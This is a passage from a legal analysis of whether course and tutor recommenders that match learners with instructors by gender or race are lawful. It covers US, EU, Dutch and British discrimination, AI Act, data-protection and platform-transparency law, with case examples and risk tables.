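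With requested matching, the university carries out the student's choice. If that choice is based on race, *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984) suggests that carrying it out is enough to create legal problems. A court had taken a child from her White mother because the mother lived with a Black man and other people might be prejudiced against the family. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the law cannot give effect to private biases, "directly or indirectly". A filter by gender is easier to defend where it serves privacy or safety, and students can often already see instructors' names and choose for themselves.

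Mixed exposure is safest when it uses no demographic attributes, for example when the university fills some places by lottery. A requirement that women teach 30% of the courses on every list treats students alike but classifies instructors by sex, so it would need an exceedingly persuasive justification. The same target for Black instructors would face strict scrutiny and probably fail.

### The four cases on a commercial platform

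This table assumes that the platform takes no federal money and sells directly to learners.

| | By gender | By race |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit matching | Depends on the state; risky in California and D.C. (inference) | Probably breaks Section 1981 (inference from a close precedent) |
| Requested matching | Depends on the state and the kind of teaching (inference) | Risky, especially for live tutoring (inference) |
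| Learned matching from behaviour alone | Hard to challenge in California; open to challenge in D.C. (inference) | No Section 1981 claim without intent (settled); open to challenge in D.C. (inference) |
| Mixed exposure by a neutral method | Lawful in most places (inference) | Lawful in most places (inference) |

If tutors are employees, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids the company to discriminate in assigning their work, and customers' preferences are generally no excuse. In *Chaney v. Plainfield Healthcare Center* (2010), a federal appeals court ruled that a nursing home acted unlawfully by following a resident's request not to have Black carers. The law has a narrow exception for sex where the job really requires a woman or a man. Courts have sometimes accepted this for intimate care, but teaching physics is unlikely to qualify.

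If the tutors are independent contractors, Title VII doesn't apply, but Section 1981 still protects them from racial discrimination and state law may protect them from sex discrimination. In November 2025 male drivers in California sued Uber and Lyft under the Unruh Act over settings that let women request women drivers. Tutors could make nearly the same argument about a filter for women tutors, because it also diverts paid work from men. A platform could reply that it offers the filter to everyone and that learners have good reasons for using it, but these defenses might fail.

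Safety is a weaker reason for a filter when lectures are recorded, but the filter also doesn't assign work to anyone, because the lectures already exist. Instructors might still lose income if the platform pays per viewer.

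## What does European and British law allow?

Matching learned from data is easier to challenge in Europe and Britain than in the United States, because a claimant doesn't have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate. European and British law also allow more deliberate help for under-represented groups. The biggest gap is that EU equality law covers racial discrimination in education but leaves much of sex discrimination there to the member states.

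### Direct and indirect discrimination

The EU legislates on equality mainly through directives, which set minimum standards that each member state must write into its own law. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), usually called the Race Equality Directive, covers education, vocational training and guidance, and goods and services offered to the public. It applies to private companies as well as public bodies, whether or not they receive public money.

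*Direct discrimination* means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of racial or ethnic origin. *Indirect discrimination* means that an apparently neutral practice puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage. An organisation can justify indirect discrimination by showing that its aim is legitimate and its methods are appropriate and necessary. The directive contains no such general defence for direct discrimination.

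A claimant first has to establish facts that suggest discrimination, and the organisation must then prove that there was none. This helps learners, because the platform holds most of the data. But organisations can still win. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) describes a case in which a dark-skinned student complained that her university's exam software had failed to recognise her face. The university proved that the software had not put her at a disadvantage compared with light-skinned students.

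The directive does not cover differences in treatment based on nationality, although other EU rules protect EU citizens from many of these. A platform that matched people by nationality as a proxy for ethnicity could still breach the directive.

*Positive action* means specific measures to prevent or compensate for a group's disadvantages. The directive permits member states to adopt such measures but doesn't require them to. In hiring cases, the EU's Court of Justice has accepted a preference for women over equally qualified men, but not an automatic one that ignores individual circumstances. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius give the example of Eindhoven University of Technology, which in 2019 reserved all its academic vacancies for women. The Dutch equality body found this too broad, but approved a version limited to disciplines where women held less than 35% of posts.

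### The gap for gender

The EU's *Council Directive 2004/113* (2004) forbids sex discrimination in goods and services, but it does not cover public or private education or the content of media and advertising. A woman who receives worse course recommendations because of her gender may have no claim under it. It is unclear whether a commercial course platform sells education or an ordinary service that the directive covers.

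Another directive, 2006/54, partly fills the gap by forbidding sex discrimination in access to vocational training and guidance. The Court of Justice has read "vocational training" broadly. In *Gravier* (1985), the Court applied the term to a course in comic-strip art because the course prepared students for an occupation, and in *Blaizot* (1988) it extended the term to most university studies. Both cases concerned fees for foreign students, so applying them to sex discrimination is an inference. If the same definition applies, EU law would protect a woman seeking a programming qualification, but probably not a girl in an ordinary school maths lesson.

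National law can go further. The Dutch Equal Treatment Act forbids businesses to discriminate by sex or race when they offer goods and services or provide educational or careers guidance. A course recommender could fall under either category. Other countries have different rules, so a platform that operates across the EU has to check each country's rules or follow the strictest.

### Two Dutch rulings on learned patterns

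The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the country's equality body, has twice applied these rules to software that learned from users' behaviour. Its decisions are advisory, but they show how a European court might reason.

The first case came from Breeze, a dating app that asked the Institute for advice in 2023. Breeze did not record ethnicity, and its matching software had no access to photographs. The software learned from profile texts and users' likes. Breeze suspected that its mostly light-skinned users preferred people of their own ethnicity and that the software therefore showed dark-skinned users less often. The Institute accepted this account without a statistical test and called the effect indirect discrimination. Because Breeze had offered no justification, the Institute said Breeze had to prevent the effect.

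Instructors from smaller ethnic groups could lose exposure in the same way on a course platform that ranks by clicks.

The second decision, on February 18, 2025, concerned job ads on Facebook. The campaign group Global Witness had placed real job ads in several countries, including the Netherlands. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, men saw 90.9% of the ads for jobs such as mechanic, and women saw 78.6% of those for jobs such as preschool teacher. Women's share of the audience differed by about 70 percentage points between the two kinds of job. This gap is far larger than the one in the American audit of college ads, but the ads in that audit were much more alike.

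The Institute found indirect sex discrimination. The algorithm learned from clicks, and Meta acknowledged that gender could be one of its inputs but failed to show that this didn't promote stereotyping. The law firm Prakken d'Oliveira, which represented the complainants, reports that the Institute said Meta had a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and take steps to neutralise it. If courts adopt this reasoning, a platform could not defend itself by saying that it had never checked for stereotyping.

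When gender is an input, such discrimination is arguably direct rather than indirect. In guidance for employers, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) describes algorithmic selection directly on sex or race as direct discrimination. A learner could make the same argument if changing only her recorded gender gave her a worse list of recommendations. If she succeeded, the platform would lose the general defence of justification.

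On October 10, 2025, France's equality body reached a similar conclusion about Facebook's job advertisements. Meta rejected the ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

A course platform accused of learned matching would probably try to justify it. Helping people find suitable courses is a legitimate aim, but a purely economic aim, such as getting more clicks, is not enough. The platform would also have to show that no workable alternative would do less harm. That would be difficult if it could reorder its lists with little loss of accuracy, as researchers have done using old course ratings.

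But a claimant must also show a disadvantage, which is again harder for a learner whom the software steered to different instructors than for one it steered to different subjects. The instructors may have the stronger claim, because they can point to lost students and income.

### Is an educational recommender "high-risk"?

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" systems. Their developers must, among other things, manage risks, examine training data for bias and allow for human oversight. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that count, including four in education:

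- deciding on access or admission, or assigning people to institutions or programmes
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer what a person learns next
- assessing the level of education a person will receive or can access
- monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of each. They aren't binding, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Applied to three kinds of recommender, the draft suggests the following:

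| System | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Video recommender that people use by choice | Not high-risk |
| Course adviser that suggests options to students | Not high-risk if it only informs their choice; high-risk if it assigns courses or helps staff decide a student's level |
| Tutor-matching service | Probably outside the education uses, but possibly high-risk under the employment ones |

A university's own course adviser could be a borderline case under the draft. The draft excludes a platform that suggests degree programmes to school pupils based on their stated preferences, because the pupils still decide where to apply. It includes systems that assign students to particular courses within an institution. Recommendations about a student's next level of education are excluded partly because the institution isn't the one using the system, and that reason doesn't apply when a university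 runs the adviser itself.

The Commission limits the entry on evaluating outcomes to evaluations that count towards a grade or qualification, although the entry looks broad enough to cover any software that uses quiz results to choose the next lesson. Under this limit, the entry covers software that marks a final exam and uses the mark to place the student, but not software that adjusts difficulty during a course.

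Recommending tutors raises a different problem because it determines who gets work. The employment uses in Annex III include allocating tasks based on a person's behaviour or personal traits, and the Commission intends them to protect freelancers and platform workers as well as employees. A service that automatically assigns pupils to tutors using ratings, engagement or gender could easily qualify. It is less clear whether a service that gives pupils a list of tutors to choose from would also qualify.

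A use listed in Annex III can be exempt from the high-risk category if the system only does something minor, such as sorting applications by grade level. But the exemption is never available to a system that *profiles* people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate or predict such things as their interests or behaviour, as nearly every personalised recommender does. A university that uses profiling to assign students to courses therefore can't claim the exemption on the grounds that the software is only preparatory. Profiling alone doesn't make a system high-risk, so a video recommender can profile its viewers and remain outside Annex III.

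None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for Annex III systems.

Since February 2025, the Act has banned software that categorises people by using their biometric data, such as face or voice measurements, to infer their race, religion or sexual orientation. A platform therefore can't scan lecturers' faces to find Black lecturers for Black learners. The ban doesn't mention gender. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* reports that the draft guidelines treat biometric categorisation by ethnic origin as high-risk, but not classification by age or gender for advertising.

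### Data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, including racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. An organisation generally can't process them without explicit consent or another specific exception. Gender isn't on the list, but a platform still needs a legal basis for using it and can't freely reuse it for an incompatible purpose. For example, a company that collected learners' gender for a diversity survey would need to check whether it may use the answers in its ranking.

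Guessing race instead of asking for it doesn't avoid the restrictions. In a 2022 Lithuanian case, the Court of Justice held that publishing the name of an official's partner could disclose special-category data, because readers could infer the official's sexual orientation. A race label that software infers from a learner's name would probably count as special-category data for the same reason.

A learner's vector is a harder case because it may reveal race even though nobody uses it for that purpose. If that potential were enough to require explicit consent, most behavioural recommenders would need it. This is a reason to doubt that courts would go that far, but the question is open.

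The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Ranking ten programming courses for a learner probably doesn't have such an effect, but automatically refusing someone a place on a course could. Having a person approve every result may not be enough to avoid the restriction. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision when a lender relied heavily on it. The same could apply to a suitability score that university staff routinely follow.

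Testing for racial bias requires some of the data that the GDPR protects most strictly. The AI Act originally made an exception for developers of high-risk systems. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the Omnibus extends the exception to organisations that use such systems and to other AI systems, where strictly necessary to prevent harms such as unlawful discrimination. A course platform that meets the safeguards could then test for racial bias even if its recommender isn't high-risk, but the exception wouldn't let it keep the race labels to match learners with instructors.

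### What platforms must tell users

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms must explain the main criteria their recommenders use and any options for changing them. The rule covers sites that publish other people's material, such as YouTube or a marketplace for independent instructors, but exempts most small companies. A university that lists only its own courses is unlikely to be covered.

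If gender is an important input, the platform has to disclose it. But if the system learned to match by gender from viewing histories, the platform may be able to accurately describe the main criterion as "what you have watched", and learners would not find out from this that they are being matched by gender.

Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to remember this choice for Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. On YouTube, such an option can prevent learned matching, because the list no longer depends on the viewer's history. But the option won't necessarily show more women, since the British YouTube audit used searches without a viewing history and still found mostly male narrators.

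### Britain

The Equality Act 2010 covers sex discrimination in education, so Britain does not have the gap found in EU law. The Act's definition of race includes nationality. Schools and universities come under its education rules, and commercial platforms come mainly under its rules on services. The Act applies to England, Wales and Scotland, and Northern Ireland has separate legislation.

Direct discrimination doesn't require a bad motive. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), decided under an earlier law, a council gave free swimming to people of pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men, so a 61-year-old man had to pay while his wife, also 61, swam free. The House of Lords held that this was direct discrimination because pension age depended on sex. Viewing history is a much less exact proxy for sex, so matching learned from it is more likely to be indirect discrimination,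 which an organisation can justify as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

The Act treats racial segregation as less favourable treatment in itself, so a platform that separated learners by race couldn't defend itself by giving each group equally good courses. The Act has no such rule for segregation by sex, but equal quality may not be a defence there either. In 2017 the Court of Appeal found that Al-Hijrah, a mixed Islamic school in Birmingham, had directly discriminated against both girls and boys by separating them from the age of nine. They received the same education, but each girl and each boy lost the chance to mix with the other sex. This reasoning applies better to live seminars, where learners would otherwise mix, than to recorded lectures.

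An exception for curriculum content lets schools and universities choose what they teach. A history department can teach a course about male rulers without having to balance it. But the exception probably doesn't protect a recommender that shows the course mainly to men, because deciding who sees a course is different from deciding what is in it. Commercial platforms can't use this exception, though a video platform might try to use a separate one for broadcasters and other "content services".

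British law allows positive action when an organisation reasonably thinks that a group is disadvantaged, has different needs or participates disproportionately little. The action must be a proportionate way to address the problem. Giving women priority for the few places with a female programming tutor might qualify. Showing them only recorded courses taught by women would be harder to defend, because a list that includes both male and female instructors might encourage them just as well.

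Universities must also consider how their decisions affect equality. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had failed in this duty because it had not taken reasonable steps to check its facial recognition software for racial or sex bias. A university that buys a recommender without asking for a bias test could face the same criticism. A provision in UK data protection law can allow organisations to use ethnicity data to monitor equality, but not to make decisions about particular people.

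The closest British case is still only a complaint. In a submission for Global Witness, the barrister Schona Jolly told Britain's equality regulator of a "strong suspicion" that Facebook's delivery of job advertisements broke the Equality Act.

### The four cases

No European or British court appears to have ruled on a recommender that matches learners with instructors. The answers below are therefore inferences.

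| | EU: race | EU: gender | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit matching | Probably unlawful, except as positive action | Depends on national law and whether the course is vocational | Race: almost certainly unlawful; gender: risky; positive action possible for both |
| Requested matching | Risky, especially for live tutoring | Easier to defend for privacy or safety | Race: risky; gender: easier to defend for privacy or safety |
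| Learned matching | Unlawful if it disadvantages a group without justification | The same, where sex equality law applies | Unlawful if it disadvantages a group without justification |
| Mixed exposure by a neutral method | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |

A learner's request creates legal risk mainly for the service that carries it out. In *Breeze*, the Institute accepted that people may prefer a particular ethnicity when choosing a date. Employers have less freedom to follow their customers' preferences. In *Feryn* (2008), a Belgian door-fitting company said publicly that it wouldn't recruit immigrants because customers didn't want them in their homes. The Court of Justice held that such a statement was direct discrimination. A tutoring service that removes Black tutors from a pupil's list could face a similar claim, since the Race Equality Directive also covers access to self-employment.

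Gender filters are easier to defend. Directive 2004/113 recognises privacy, decency and the protection of victims of sexual violence as possible reasons for single-sex services, and British law has similar exceptions. These rules don't specifically approve tutor filters, but they give a much stronger case to a student whom a tutor has harassed than to a man who doubts that women understand physics. The UK Supreme Court ruled in April 2025 that "sex" in the Equality Act means biological sex, so a service that relies on a single-sex exception can't assume that a filter based on gender identity will qualify. If a service asks learners why they want a filter, it could also end up collecting information about their religion, which is special-category data.

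As in the United States, a target for women instructors is riskier than a method that ignores demographic attributes. The Institute told Breeze that correcting a biased algorithm isn't positive action, because it gives the disadvantaged group an equal position instead of a privileged one. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius cite Weerts and colleagues, who agree with the Institute but expect courts following existing case law to treat such corrections as quotas.

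Which view applies could depend on the baseline. In the COCO course data, women had about 17% of the catalogue but 10% of the exposure. Raising their exposure to 17% looks like a correction, while raising it to 50% looks like positive action and would need a stronger justification. A platform could reduce the risk by promoting a woman's course only over courses that are about equally relevant. This resembles the preference between equally qualified candidates that the Court has accepted in hiring.
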